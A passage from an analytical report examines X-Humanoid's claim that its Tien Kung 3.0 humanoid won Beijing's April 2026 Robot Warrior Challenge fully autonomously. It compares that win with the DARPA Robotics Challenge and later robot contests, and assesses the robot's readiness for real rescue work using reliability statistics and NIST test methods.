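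By the second Games, in August 2026, stored maps were replacing line following. Han Gang, a motion control specialist at X-Humanoid, told Beijing News that the robots had a ranging sensor on their heads and a 3D map of the stadium they had built before the races. They used the map to find their position to within centimetres and ran along a planned path in their lane. An operator gave each robot the command to start after the gun. At the finish, officials told operators by intercom when to stop the robots remotely.

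In Beijing Youth Daily's *“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026), Wang Haihua, a deputy general manager of X-Humanoid, said the rules of those same Games required full autonomy with zero human intervention throughout. So Wang's "zero human intervention" allowed a human to start and stop the robot, and "fully autonomous" allowed a stored map and a planned path. X-Humanoid may have used the words the same way in April.

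| Event | What guided the robot | Prepared beforehand | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon, April 2025 (Tien Kung Ultra) | Radio beacon | Not reported | Engineers ran alongside |
| Track races, August 2025 (Tien Kung Ultra) | Lane lines, seen by camera | Lines painted on the track | No remote control, according to X-Humanoid |
| Warrior Challenge, April 2026 (Tien Kung 3.0) | Its own sensors, according to X-Humanoid | No scripts, according to X-Humanoid; map not mentioned | None, according to X-Humanoid |
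| Autonomous track races, August 2026 | Position on a stored map | 3D map and planned path | Start and stop commands |

### Human help in the 2026 half-marathon

The half-marathon on the day after the Warrior Challenge shows that a contest's definition of autonomy can decide who wins. A remote-controlled Honor robot finished first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, according to CGTN (2026). The rules multiplied remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2, which raised its result to about 57:59, so the title went to Honor's autonomous robot, which had finished in 50:26.

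The multiplier was meant to encourage work on autonomous navigation, as Liang Liang of the Chinese Institute of Electronics explained in Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026). About 40% of the teams chose the autonomous class.

The rules of the autonomous class allowed teams to intervene by hand in four types of situation, and the winner may have needed this help. Yang (2026) reported in *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* that the winning robot hit a barricade in the final sprint, fell, and finished after staff made adjustments. But Yang may have been describing Honor's remote-controlled robot, which had the same name and better fits Yang's statement that the robot that fell had led from the start.

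If the robot that fell was the autonomous one, the judges' treatment of the fall decided the race. The Beijing government (2025) had said in its advance notice that the organisers would adjust the results of teams that finished with "non-autonomous assistance". A multiplier of 1.2 would have raised the winner's time from 50:26 to about 60:31, behind the remote-controlled robot. The organisers left the time unchanged, so either they did not count the staff's help as such assistance or the staff helped the other robot.

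A place in an autonomous class is therefore weaker evidence of full autonomy than it seems. Under rules like the half-marathon's, Tien Kung 3.0 could have won such a class even if someone had helped it up. X-Humanoid's claim that nobody intervened at all goes further than those rules required.

### What would settle the question

Five kinds of evidence would make the claim much easier to check.

A full, unedited video would show whether anyone touched the robot, whether it fell and how long it paused before each obstacle. It would be most useful if it also showed the team's operators. Even then, it could not show what was stored in the robot's computer.

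A referee's log would record the control mode and any intervention. The judges must have kept some record of this if they ranked the control modes separately, but it might not cover commands sent from a laptop.

A score sheet would show which obstacles the robot passed and which other teams it beat.

The number of attempts matters because X-Humanoid entered four teams. If each team had a 30% chance of a run without human help, the chance that at least one would manage it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. With two attempts per team, it would be 94%. The company could truthfully report an unaided run by the winner even if most of its runs had needed help.

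Finally, the contest's policy on maps would show whether teams could scan the arena before the start, and whether the organisers moved anything afterwards.

Searches in English and Chinese turn up none of the five, though a video may exist on a Chinese platform that search engines cover poorly. X-Humanoid's release has a photograph of Tien Kung 3.0 on what the caption calls complex terrain, and Zhao published photographs of humanoids on the course without naming them. Neither source's photographs can establish whether someone was steering the robots.

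X-Humanoid could probably supply more evidence. It wrote that its teams and the university teams had generated "validation data" at the contest. A robot's software normally records the commands it receives, so a log of the winning run could show whether any came from a person. An outside engineer would have to confirm that the log was complete.

### The release's other statements

Some of X-Humanoid's other statements in the release are easier to test, and several are true only in a narrow sense.

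The claim that Tien Kung 3.0 was "the only full-size robot in the competition" can be true only if "robot" means the model rather than a single machine. If X-Humanoid's four teams and one team from each of the two universities it named all used Tien Kung 3.0, at least six of the 36 teams had a full-size humanoid.

It might not be true even of the model. For the half-marathon, the Beijing government announced that each organisation could enter at most three teams with the same model of robot. The Warrior Challenge may not have had this limit, but if it did, X-Humanoid's fourth team must have used a different model. Most of the company's other humanoids at the time were also about as tall as an adult. The Belt and Road Portal reported that many teams in that weekend's half-marathon used a few standard robots, including Tien Kung, and competed mainly on software.

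Zhao reported that teams could use remote control, and X-Humanoid itself wrote that most of the other robots needed help, so the phrase "a fully autonomous Robot Warrior Challenge" cannot describe the whole contest. "First winner" adds nothing to "winner", because the contest had never been held before.

The name "Warrior Intelligent Mobility Award" suggests a prize for one class or one quality. Smithsonian Magazine lists several such prizes at the half-marathon, for completion, best endurance, best gait control and best design. X-Humanoid called its win a championship and claimed the highest overall score, but it did not specify whether the title or the score covered the whole contest or one class.

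It seems most likely that Tien Kung 3.0 won the autonomous class or the humanoid ranking within it, which would fit all these statements. That would be a smaller win than the release suggests, because remote-controlled robots would have been ranked separately, and their need for an operator would not have affected Tien Kung 3.0's place.

It is also unclear which robots needed preset routes or intervention on the spot. If any of them were in the autonomous class, that class allowed such help, and winning it would not prove that Tien Kung 3.0 ran without help. The scoring may also have given little weight to whether a robot had help. For the October edition, the organisers changed the scoring to put more emphasis on perception and independent decisions, according to 新京报's *2026机器人勇士挑战赛秋季赛10月18日举办 机器人过陷阱蹚积水比的是真干活* (2026).

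X-Humanoid listed "fine manipulation" among the challenges of the course, but none of the three tasks it credits to Tien Kung 3.0 clearly involved any. The company did not claim that the robot had opened a door or handled a small object.

### Reasons to believe the claim

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to think that Tien Kung 3.0 crossed its obstacles without a driver. The contest took place in a public park in front of rival engineers, who would be more likely than ordinary spectators to notice someone using a controller beside the robot. No complaint about the result has turned up, but this is weak evidence because few journalists covered the contest.

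Because the autonomous mode was separate, X-Humanoid could also have openly entered its robot for remote operation if the robot had not been ready to run alone. The company had four teams to divide between the two modes. In the half-marathon, by contrast, remote control made it almost impossible to win.

The company's later results suggest that it can generally build robots that navigate on their own. In August 2026, Tien Kung Ultra won the 1,500 metres in 2 minutes and 21 seconds, averaging 10.6 metres per second, in an event that required autonomy after the start. Chen Bin, who managed the track events, told Beijing News that operators had followed their robots with remote controls in 2025 but could no longer keep up.

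That was a different robot on a flat track, so the result is only indirect evidence of how Tien Kung 3.0 handles obstacles. The organisers of the August Games required autonomy in every track event except the 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle races. They did not give a reason, but they may have expected too few robots to manage obstacles alone. X-Humanoid's claim for April is therefore more ambitious than a claim of autonomy in a running race.

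The claim of full autonomy is still not extraordinary. Several research groups have shown humanoids crossing gaps, beams and stairs using only onboard sensors to guide their feet. A student team from Beijing Information Science and Technology University also chose the autonomous mode for the October contest. Team member Zhao Junjie told 新京报 that they wanted their robot to progress gradually from preset actions towards understanding the terrain and choosing its own movements. A company with a much larger staff could plausibly have reached that stage by April.

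There is less reason to believe that the robot started without a map. Teams in Beijing's robot contests normally prepare on the course itself. More than 70 half-marathon teams, some of them autonomous, took part in a full test run a week before the race, according to the Beijing government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026). For the October event, the Warrior Challenge organisers provided a simulation of all 14 tasks, which users downloaded more than 200 times in its first week. The Beijing Municipal Government reported that the training camp for the April contest opened on 8 March, almost six weeks beforehand. By 2 April, the organisers were opening the finished arena for practice, according to 思瀚. X-Humanoid's robots also raced with a stored map in August. Unless the April rules prohibited it, the company had good reason to scan the arena beforehand. A scan would have given Tien Kung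 3.0 the positions of the fixed obstacles before the run.

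## How does the win compare with other robot contests?

The closest forerunner of the Warrior Challenge was the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, held 11 years earlier in Pomona, California. On 5 and 6 June 2015, 23 teams sent robots through a mock disaster site. DARPA published every team's score, so the finals are still useful for comparison. Since 2015, some contests have started to reward robots for working without an operator.

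### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, a US Defense Department research agency, started its Robotics Challenge after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Workers there tried to open vents by hand to relieve the pressure in a reactor, but radiation drove them back. Hydrogen explosions later wrecked several reactor buildings. DARPA wanted robots that could do such work in buildings made for people, with ordinary doors, stairs and tools.

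Each robot had an hour for eight tasks:

1. Drive a small utility vehicle along a short course.
2. Get out of the vehicle.
3. Open a door and go through it.
4. Turn a valve.
5. Cut a hole in a wall with a power tool.
6. Do a surprise task, such as pulling a lever, which changed from one day to the next.
7. Cross uneven blocks or push through debris.
8. Climb a flight of stairs.

Each task was worth one point, and time decided ties. Teams had one run each day, and the better run counted. The robots had no safety ropes. If one fell and could not get up, its team could go onto the course and help it, for a ten-minute penalty.

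The operators sat out of sight of the course and relied on what the robot sent back. DARPA deliberately made the radio link worse while the robot was inside the mock building. A slow connection of 9,600 bits per second stayed open, but a fast one of about 300 megabits per second worked only in one-second bursts, with gaps of up to 30 seconds.

The slow connection could carry 30 joint angles of 16 bits each about 20 times a second, so the operators could follow the robot's posture. A compressed camera picture of 30 kilobytes would have taken 25 seconds to send. In practice, operators had to wait for a burst to see anything new, and the picture they were looking at could be half a minute old.

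A fall takes about a second, too fast for an operator to balance a robot over such a link, so the robots balanced themselves. Many teams also left the details of arm movements to software. An operator might mark the valve's position in a 3D view and approve a planned movement, which the robot then carried out. The operator still identified the objects and decided what to do next.

Team KAIST from South Korea won with all eight points in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, about five and a half minutes per task. Its robot, DRC-HUBO, could kneel and roll on wheels built into its legs, so it walked only where it had to. Two other teams completed all eight tasks, in 50:26 and 55:15.

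Many of the other robots fell, some while getting out of the vehicle and others at the door or on the blocks. Teams later traced many of these failures to operators' mistakes rather than to the balance software. Carnegie Mellon University's CHIMP was the only robot that fell and got up without help. Its four tracked limbs made it far more stable than a robot on two feet.

### What changed between 2015 and April 2026

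If X-Humanoid's account is right, Tien Kung 3.0 itself did the part of the job that the 2015 teams mostly left to people. It had to recognise an obstacle, or find it on a map, and start the right movement without anyone's approval, so losing its radio link would not have stopped it.

The Beijing course was probably harder to move through too, since the 2015 course had no known counterpart to its pendulum, row of posts or jumps over gaps. The KAIST robot's wheels would have helped little with any of these. Much of the progress since then has been in legs and balance, as the recovery tests on Tien Kung 3.0 also suggest.

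The April course compares much less favourably on tasks that use the hands. Five of DARPA's eight tasks required the robot to operate something: the vehicle, the door, the valve, the power tool and the surprise object. A robot that could only walk well could therefore earn at most three points. In April, the known tasks of this kind were opening doors and building a flood dam, and X-Humanoid did not claim its robot had done either.

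The contests also differ in how freely teams could choose their tasks. KAIST's robot had to complete every task to score eight in 2015, whereas Tien Kung 3.0 could have earned its unpublished score in April on a small selection of the obstacles. Tien Kung 3.0 almost certainly walked better, but its win does not show that it is a better disaster robot than KAIST's.

### Outdoors in Hong Kong

ATEC2025, a robot contest held outdoors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in December 2025, combined walking with handling objects. The robots had to sort litter, water plants, navigate rough ground and cross a suspension bridge. The scoring favoured robots that worked without an operator. A team from Zhejiang University won.

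Light and vegetation make it harder for a robot to perceive its surroundings outdoors than in a purpose-built hall. Sunlight can drown out the pattern that some depth cameras project, and a lidar registers tall grass as solid ground even though a foot sinks through it. A suspension bridge sways under the robot's steps, so a foothold can move after the robot has chosen it.

Four legs help on most of a course like this. A quadruped can keep three feet down on a swaying bridge, and it can carry an arm on its back to pick up litter. Wheels at the ends of the legs save energy on paths but can drop into gaps between planks. A humanoid's main advantages are its reach and its two arms, which let it, for example, hold a plant aside while watering it. The overall result does not show which body type is best, because the teams' software and arms also differed.

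The Warrior Challenge cannot settle it either, because it ranks humanoids and quadrupeds separately.

### The obstacle race of August 2026

Four months after the Warrior Challenge, X-Humanoid's robots competed on obstacles again, this time in a timed 400-metre race at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Zhang and Chen reported that a team called Tianjiao won the race on 24 August in 4 minutes and 11.44 seconds. AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker, came second, and a team called Tiangong came third. Both Tianjiao and Tiangong used X-Humanoid's technology.

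The winning robot was most likely Tien Kung Omni, the company's small model, rather than Tien Kung 3.0. Zhang and Chen wrote that the Tianjiao team had won the flat 400 metres the day before with a "shy face-covering" run. Beijing News described the same odd posture, with arms held out in front and body low, and named the robot as Tien Kung Omni. There is no sign that the team changed robots overnight, though it could have.

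Team names at these Games don't reliably show which robot competed. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) lists the Tianzhuo team as the winner of the 1,500 metres, while 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily) identifies the robot as Tien Kung Ultra. The "Tiangong" team that came third in the obstacle race could have used any robot in the Tien Kung family.

The winning time on the obstacle course works out to 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. 北京青年报 reported that the winner of the small-robot class on the flat track finished in 45.66 seconds, or 8.8 metres per second. If both times belong to Omni, the obstacles made it five and a half times slower. Zhang and Chen did not list the obstacles or count the falls, so the robot may have spent some of that time getting up.

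This race was also exempt from the Games' rule that track robots had to run autonomously. The reports do not make clear whether a person steered the winner. X-Humanoid had prepared a new method of mapping ground heights for the event, so the robot probably chose its own footholds even if an operator steered it. The win supports the company's claims about balance and perception, but not its claim that a robot can cross a whole course alone.

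In April, X-Humanoid stressed that its full-size robot had beaten smaller, more agile ones. In August, its own small robot apparently came first. The two results are compatible because the April contest rewarded the number of obstacles passed, while the August race rewarded speed. But a small humanoid clearly had no general disadvantage on obstacles.

X-Humanoid's technology was likely to win medals somewhere because it had so many entries, though that alone does not explain two of the top three places in one race. Wang Haihua, the X-Humanoid manager, told 北京青年报 that the company and more than 30 universities, institutes and other partners had entered over 60 teams with almost 200 robots. They took part in nearly 200 contests, from gymnastics to emergency work.

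### Putting out a fire at the same Games

The Games also included a firefighting contest that resembled DARPA's course more closely than the obstacle race did. According to *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* (Sun, 2026), 23 teams competed at a Beijing fire brigade, and each had 30 minutes for three tasks. A robot had to find two simulated hazardous substances and send back pictures of them. It then had to find and close three open valves of different types. Finally, it had to find a fire and an extinguisher and spray the fire.

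The organisers randomly chose the valves and the locations of the hazardous substances. A team could still scan the building beforehand, but could not store the positions of everything the robot had to find. Such a contest therefore tests perception better than a fixed course does.

Beijing Daily's *人形机器人化身“应急抢险员”* (2026) described a winding route between white panels, with a pile of bricks and wooden slats in the middle. Robots lost points for touching a panel or leaving the area. They could start a task only after the judges had passed the previous one, so a team could not skip the valves and go straight to the fire.

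Most robots coped with the first task, but the other two were much harder. One robot crouched beside an extinguisher and reached for the handle several times without gripping it, then knocked the extinguisher over and failed the attempt. Over the two days, few teams got as far as putting out the fire, which firefighters lit in a barrel.

A team from AgiBot did finish. Its members said the extinguisher weighed far more than most humanoid grippers can hold, so they had fitted a hook to the robot's wrist to carry the weight. This was sensible, but it shows how much the result depended on knowing the equipment in advance. The robot would need different hardware for a tool that cannot hang from a hook.

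#### A price on remote control

Teams in the firefighting contest could choose remote or fully autonomous operation, but remote operation earned at most half the points for each task, so a perfect remote run was worth 150 of the 300 points. If the three tasks carried equal weight, an autonomous robot that passed only the first two would score 200 and beat a perfect remote run.

Because the rule halves points earned with an operator, a team benefits from using one only if it expects remote control to more than double the robot's score before the reduction. Suppose a team expects its robot to earn 60 points alone, or 200 with an operator, which the rule reduces to 100. The team should use the operator, but not if the robot could earn 110 points alone.

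Some teams evidently used human operators. Competitors told Beijing Daily that sunlight and flames interfered with what operators saw in their virtual-reality headsets. The article does not give the number of teams that chose each mode or the mode that the successful teams used.

Halving the points is a much heavier penalty than the 20% that remote-controlled robots received in the half-marathon.

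#### Twelve copies of one robot

In table tennis at the Games, all 12 teams used the same 1.73-metre humanoid, so only their software could make the difference. Tang Minqin, who headed the event's organising committee, told Zhang and Chen that the robots used no remote control, scripts or preset actions. A robot had about 0.3 seconds to see the ball, predict its path, choose a stroke and swing.

Tang's description is almost the same as X-Humanoid's account of Tien Kung 3.0's run in April, but Tang is an organiser describing every team, while X-Humanoid is the winner describing its own run. A stored sequence is also useless against the ball because each return is different. On a fixed obstacle course, spectators cannot easily rule out that a robot is repeating a rehearsed route.

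When teams compete with identical robots, a win is also better evidence of how well the winning team programmed them. In April, Tien Kung 3.0's height, strong joints and large feet could all have contributed to the result, along with its software.

### The second Robot Warrior Challenge

The most direct comparison is with the second Robot Warrior Challenge, held on 18 October 2026 in Nanhaizi Park, like the first. It had 29 teams from companies, universities and schools, seven fewer than in April. The outdoor site was much larger, at about 6,500 square metres, but had 14 challenges instead of 17. That is about 460 square metres per challenge, more than three times as much as in April. The robots may therefore have had to travel farther between obstacles and find their way to them, though some of the extra space could have been for spectators.

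The organisers built the challenges around emergency rescue, industrial inspection and city operations. 北京青年报 reported that robots worked through the course continuously and accumulated points. Ma and Zhang name some tasks that 北京青年报 left out.

| Open to | Number | Known tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All robots | 5 | Broken bridge, rubble |
| Humanoids | 4 | Opening a door, handling explosives, closing a valve, putting out a fire |
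| Quadrupeds and wheeled quadrupeds | 4 | Inspecting a utility tunnel, restoring power, a water emergency, delivering goods over obstacles |
| Humanoids, as a bonus | 1 | Plum-blossom posts |

China Daily's *Robot teams compete in scenario challenges in Beijing E-Town* (2026) also describes steep slopes, tight spaces, stairs to descend, uneven ground and water that robots had to wade through to clear hazards. Water is a new difficulty if the "rapids climb" in April was dry. It hides the ground from cameras and lidar and can get into motors and electronics.

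#### More work for the hands

All four tasks for humanoids required hands. In the fire task, the robot had to pick up an extinguisher, aim it at the source and spray. Each step depends on the one before, so a robot that grips the cylinder at the wrong angle may be unable to point the nozzle. The list closely resembles DARPA's. Both include a door and a valve and require the robot to use a tool made for people.

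A humanoid that was good only at walking could therefore compete in six of its ten challenges. The organisers did not publish the points for each challenge, so it is unclear whether that was enough to win. From what is known of the April course, the October course was a better test of a robot meant for disaster work, and a harder one for Tien Kung 3.0. Nothing known about the April run shows how well the robot can use its hands.

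People saw robots attempt the new tasks. 池 described a quadruped shifting its weight to cross the broken bridge and a wheeled quadruped lifting a front foot to reset a switch. A humanoid picked up an extinguisher and pointed it at a simulated fire. This October task was easier in one respect than the August contest, where the fire was real and its heat and light could disturb the sensors.

#### The entrants

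北京青年报 visited three of the teams during practice. MirrorMe Technology (镜识科技), a Beijing company, brought a wheeled quadruped called BPW that can carry 20 kilograms. The robot's IP66 rating means its casing keeps out dust and strong jets of water. The rating does not cover submersion, which could happen to a low joint when a robot wades. The company's product manager, Deng Haoran, hoped the contest would help improve the robot's waterproofing and gait.

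A Shenzhen company, 越甲灵动, also entered a wheeled quadruped. Its chief technology officer, Lou Yufeng, said the hardest part was physically interacting with real objects, because conditions on the course differed from those in the laboratory. Robots in the firefighting contest likewise had more trouble with valves and extinguishers than with finding a box.

The third team came from Beijing Jingshan School and used Oli, a humanoid made by LimX Dynamics. The pupils recorded each practice run, looked for the cause of every failure and adjusted their remote-control technique. Their teacher, Liu Yulin, said the aim was to go from one successful demonstration to succeeding reliably. Reliability is also an open question for Tien Kung 3.0, because X-Humanoid published only one winning run and did not say how many attempts the robot made.

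A school team took part, which suggests that crossing at least some obstacles by remote control no longer requires a specialist laboratory. A team can buy a humanoid that already balances by itself and concentrate on steering it. But a company with its own perception and control software has an advantage when the robot must handle the obstacles autonomously.

#### Scoring and results

The revised scoring put more weight on practical on-site work, perception and independent decisions. With 29 teams in six categories, each category had fewer than five teams on average.

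It is unclear how the new criteria applied to remote-controlled robots. If an operator sees an obstacle on a screen and decides how to approach it, the judges can hardly credit the robot with perceiving it. They may have used different score sheets for remote-controlled and autonomous robots, or assigned more points to challenges that are hard to complete without good perception.

No list of winners or team scores has turned up in English or Chinese. Beijing News published a video with a short description of the course on the evening of the contest, and China Daily published a report two days later. Neither written report names a winner, so the results of autonomous and remote-controlled teams can't be compared.

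There is also no evidence that X-Humanoid entered. The three teams in the 北京青年报 report used other makers' robots, but the other 26 teams are unaccounted for. If Tien Kung 3.0 did compete, a second win would have strengthened the case that the April result was not a one-off. A defeat would also have been informative, especially if the robot had lost points on the tasks for hands. The April win is the only known result from either edition of the Warrior Challenge, and it was reported by the winner.

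### The contests side by side

The table leaves out table tennis, which has no obstacles. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Contest | Terrain | Manipulation | Autonomy | Teams | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, June 2015 | Mock disaster site with blocks, debris and stairs | Vehicle, door, valve, power tool, surprise task | Operators over a poor radio link; robots balanced by themselves | 23 | Scores for all teams; winner 8 of 8 in 44:28 |
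| ATEC2025, December 2025 | Outdoor campus, suspension bridge | Sorting litter, watering plants | Scoring favoured autonomy | – | Zhejiang University team won |
| Robot Warrior Challenge, April 2026 | Bridges, posts, gaps, slopes, pendulum | Doors, flood dam | Remote or autonomous | 36 | Tien Kung 3.0's win, announced by its maker without a score |
| Firefighting at the World Humanoid Robot Games, August 2026 | Winding route with a pile of bricks and wood | Valves, fire extinguisher | Remote operation earned at most half the points | 23 | Few teams put out the fire; AgiBot was among those that finished |
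| 400 m obstacle race at the same Games | Obstacles on a 400 m course | None reported | Exempt from the full-autonomy rule | – | Top three; winner in 4:11.44, probably Tien Kung Omni |
| Robot Warrior Challenge, October 2026 | Broken bridge, rubble, slopes, stairs, water | Door, explosives, valve, fire extinguisher, switches | Remote or autonomous, in separate categories | 29 | None found |

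## How close is this to real rescue work?

Nothing published so far shows that Tien Kung 3.0 could work at a real disaster site. X-Humanoid gave no figures for the robot's resistance to heat, water or smoke in its launch release or its release on the April win. One successful run is also weak evidence of how often a robot will succeed. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Ma and Zhang that the biggest bottleneck for such robots is working reliably on their own in smoke, water, darkness and rubble.

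### What a disaster site adds

In a collapsed building, nobody can map the route beforehand. A passage may end at a fallen wall, so the robot has to explore, remember where it has been and find its way back. X-Humanoid describes route planning as one of Tien Kung 3.0's abilities, but neither release reports a search of an unfamiliar building.

Loose rubble can move when the robot steps on it. Suppose a 20-kilogram slab lies across a brick like a seesaw, with its centre 20 centimetres from the brick on the side that touches the ground. The slab's weight holds that side down with a torque of about 39 newton metres. If Tien Kung 3.0 puts its full weight on the other side, 10 centimetres from the brick, it applies 61 newton metres in the opposite direction and the slab tips. A 30-kilogram robot would apply only 29, and the slab would stay put. A depth camera would show the same flat, solid surface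 in both cases. X-Humanoid said in a statement carried by RoboticsTomorrow that strong joints keep the robot stable on uneven and cluttered ground, but it did not specify whether that ground could shift.

**Smoke** weakens the light that cameras and lidars depend on. If it blocks half the light over each metre, less than 2% of a laser pulse's light survives the 6-metre round trip to a wall 3 metres away. The smoke also reflects some of the pulse, which can look like a solid object. Firefighters use thermal cameras because infrared radiation passes through smoke more easily, but neither X-Humanoid's releases nor Humanoid.Guide lists one on Tien Kung 3.0. Even mild image problems can reduce performance. In a simulated robot-control benchmark, noise and a blocked lens lowered the scores of all four general-purpose AI models tested, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini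 4*.

**Heat** makes it harder for motors to cool down. If the windings can safely reach 120°C, they can warm by 95 degrees in air at 25°C, but by only 60 degrees in air at 60°C. Because a motor's heat rises roughly with the square of its torque, that smaller margin cuts the torque it can sustain by about a fifth. Lithium-ion batteries also have an upper temperature limit of around 60°C. The robot could crouch to avoid the hot gas under the ceiling, but crouching puts the most load on its knees.

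In a **chemical leak**, a robot has the advantage of not breathing the fumes, but corrosive liquids can still attack its seals and cables. If the gas is flammable, a spark from a motor or connector could cause an explosion. Robots used around flammable gas need special protection against sparks, which neither release mentions.

Water can get into joints, connectors and the battery. Humanoid.Guide lists no water and dust protection rating for the robot, possibly only because X-Humanoid did not supply one. A fire brigade would need to know how well the robot resists water before sending it under hoses.

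Autonomy should help most when a robot **loses radio contact**. Humanoid.Guide lists 5G, Wi-Fi and Ethernet connections, and concrete and steel can block the two wireless ones. An Ethernet cable would keep working, but it could snag on rubble and pull the robot off balance. Xinhua's *Beijing's 'Embodied Tien Kung' Humanoid Robot Connects to Satellite in Pioneering Trial* (2026) reports that X-Humanoid linked a Tien Kung robot directly to a low-orbit satellite in January 2026 and sent the robot's camera images over the link. Such a link could replace a mobile network knocked out by an earthquake, but it would not help much under a collapsed floor because it needs a fairly clear view of the sky.

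**Battery life** limits how far the robot can go into a disaster site. Humanoid.Guide's lower estimate is 90 minutes, enough to walk 6 kilometres on flat ground at the robot's listed walking speed. If rubble slowed it to a tenth of that speed, it would cover 600 metres and have to turn back after 300, even if climbing used no extra power.

Victims may be lying where the robot needs to step. If Tien Kung 3.0 fell on someone, it could release about as much energy as a 56-kilogram weight dropped from 1 metre. Humanoid.Guide lists the robot as safe with humans but cites no test.

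The robot probably could not drag an adult to safety either. Pulling an 80-kilogram person across concrete takes about 390 newtons if the coefficient of friction is 0.5. A 62-kilogram robot can push against the floor with only about 365 newtons if the coefficient under its soles is 0.6, so its feet would slip before the person moved. It would be more useful for finding victims, bringing them a radio or water, or shutting off a valve near them.

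### How much one good run proves

Suppose a robot's true success rate is *p*, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of *n* successes in *n* runs is then *p*ⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were any lower, an unbroken series of *n* successes would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Runs, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
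|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A single success therefore rules out only success rates below 5%. If X-Humanoid's win was the best of four runs, one for each of its teams, the bound drops to 1.3%, because four attempts give a poor robot more chances to succeed once. Tien Kung 3.0 very likely succeeds much more often than that, but the evidence for this comes from what its makers and other groups have shown in tests, since one run cannot establish a high success rate.

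Small failure rates also add up over a long route. A robot that passes each obstacle 95% of the time gets through ten in a row only 60% of the time. To get through all ten 95% of the time, it has to pass each one about 99.5% of the time. Demonstrating that rate on a single obstacle would take about 600 runs without a failure.

These figures assume that failures are independent, but at a disaster site they often aren't. If smoke blinds the robot at one obstacle, it will probably blind it at the next one too. Ten successes in clear air would then be almost no guide to how the robot would perform in smoke, even if the lower bound looks good.

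### How emergency services test robots

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on this problem for years and leads the development of more than 50 test methods for "response robots", which ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes as standards. One of the people behind the tests told Federal News Network that emergency services had been buying robots without knowing what they could do, and that the early ones were not ready for the job.

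Each test isolates one ability, such as climbing stairs, crossing gravel or searching a maze. The robot repeats the task 10, 20 or 30 times, depending on how often it fails. The usual aim is 80% reliability with 80% confidence, according to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, though whoever pays for the test can set a stricter target. The score form in NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021) turns this into a simple rule:

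| Repetitions | Most faults allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 |
| 30 | 3 |

A robot with a true success rate of 80% has an 11% chance of completing its first ten runs without a fault. If it is allowed to continue to 20 and then 30 runs, its chance of passing at one of the three stages rises to just under 20%, which matches the target's 80% confidence level.

On NIST's form for a driving test, touching the robot or giving the operator any visual or spoken help counts as a fault. According to NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022), the operator works from a remote location without a view of the course. Testers can repeat the task in the dark, at less than 1 lux, and some versions have debris on the stairs or sand or gravel on slopes.

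NIST encourages practice. It aims to measure a known ability accurately enough for buyers to compare results from different sites. A familiar course is therefore not a weakness if the testers publish the dimensions, the number of attempts and the faults. The organisers of the April contest published none of these.

For comparison, the Noetix E1 humanoid described earlier crossed stepping stones in 20 out of 20 attempts, which would meet the 80% target. It failed to cross a gap in two of 20 attempts, so it would need ten more attempts with at most one failure to meet the target. Those were a research group's own trials, not NIST tests.

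Even a robot that meets the target may fail one time in five at each task. At that rate, it would complete ten tasks in a row only 11% of the time if every failure ended the mission. Tracked robots can often back away from an obstacle and try again, but a humanoid that falls may damage itself or land on something that keeps it from getting up.

The tests also measure finding things and recognising them separately. In NIST's older results from random mazes, different remotely operated robots found between 65% and 100% of 20 targets, and their operators identified between 26% and 100% of those found. A rescue robot that walks well can still fail at a search if it passes a victim without recognising a hand under the dust.

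NIST has also designed terrain for legged robots out of stacked plastic crates. It originally intended them for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, but the robots there were too big and heavy, so the organisers used cinder blocks instead. *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* (Norton, 2025) lists the ASTM tests for mobility, dexterity, sensors, endurance and mapping as applicable to humanoids. X-Humanoid could therefore have Tien Kung 3.0 tested without waiting for new standards.

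### Results that include failures

Several developers and testers published success rates for robots in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 used the model to pick metal brackets from bins and put them in containers in the right order. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

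Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts its 96% success rate is based on, so the precision of that rate is unknown. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the 95% lower bound on its true success rate is about 82%. For 960 of 1,000, the bound is about 95%. The published rate is still more informative than a report of one success, because it shows that the robot sometimes fails.

Robots running the same model did less well on other tasks. They closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, took down a hanging cup 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Sweeping up loose material is probably closer to clearing debris than picking brackets is.

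Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives a more complete account. The company let general-purpose language models control a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and kept its notes and code. It then made ten more attempts, each in a new scene with a different room, lighting and layout.

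The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It was perfect on a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt, and every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without moving a package. On the other six tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts, and no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. Despite the 61% average, then, the robot can be relied on for some jobs and is useless for others. A fire brigade would need to know Tien Kung 3.0's success rate on each obstacle.

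Because the scene changed before every scored attempt, these results are also a better guide to performance in unfamiliar places than results from a fixed course that teams could practise on. But this was a simulation, with no smoke or shifting ground.

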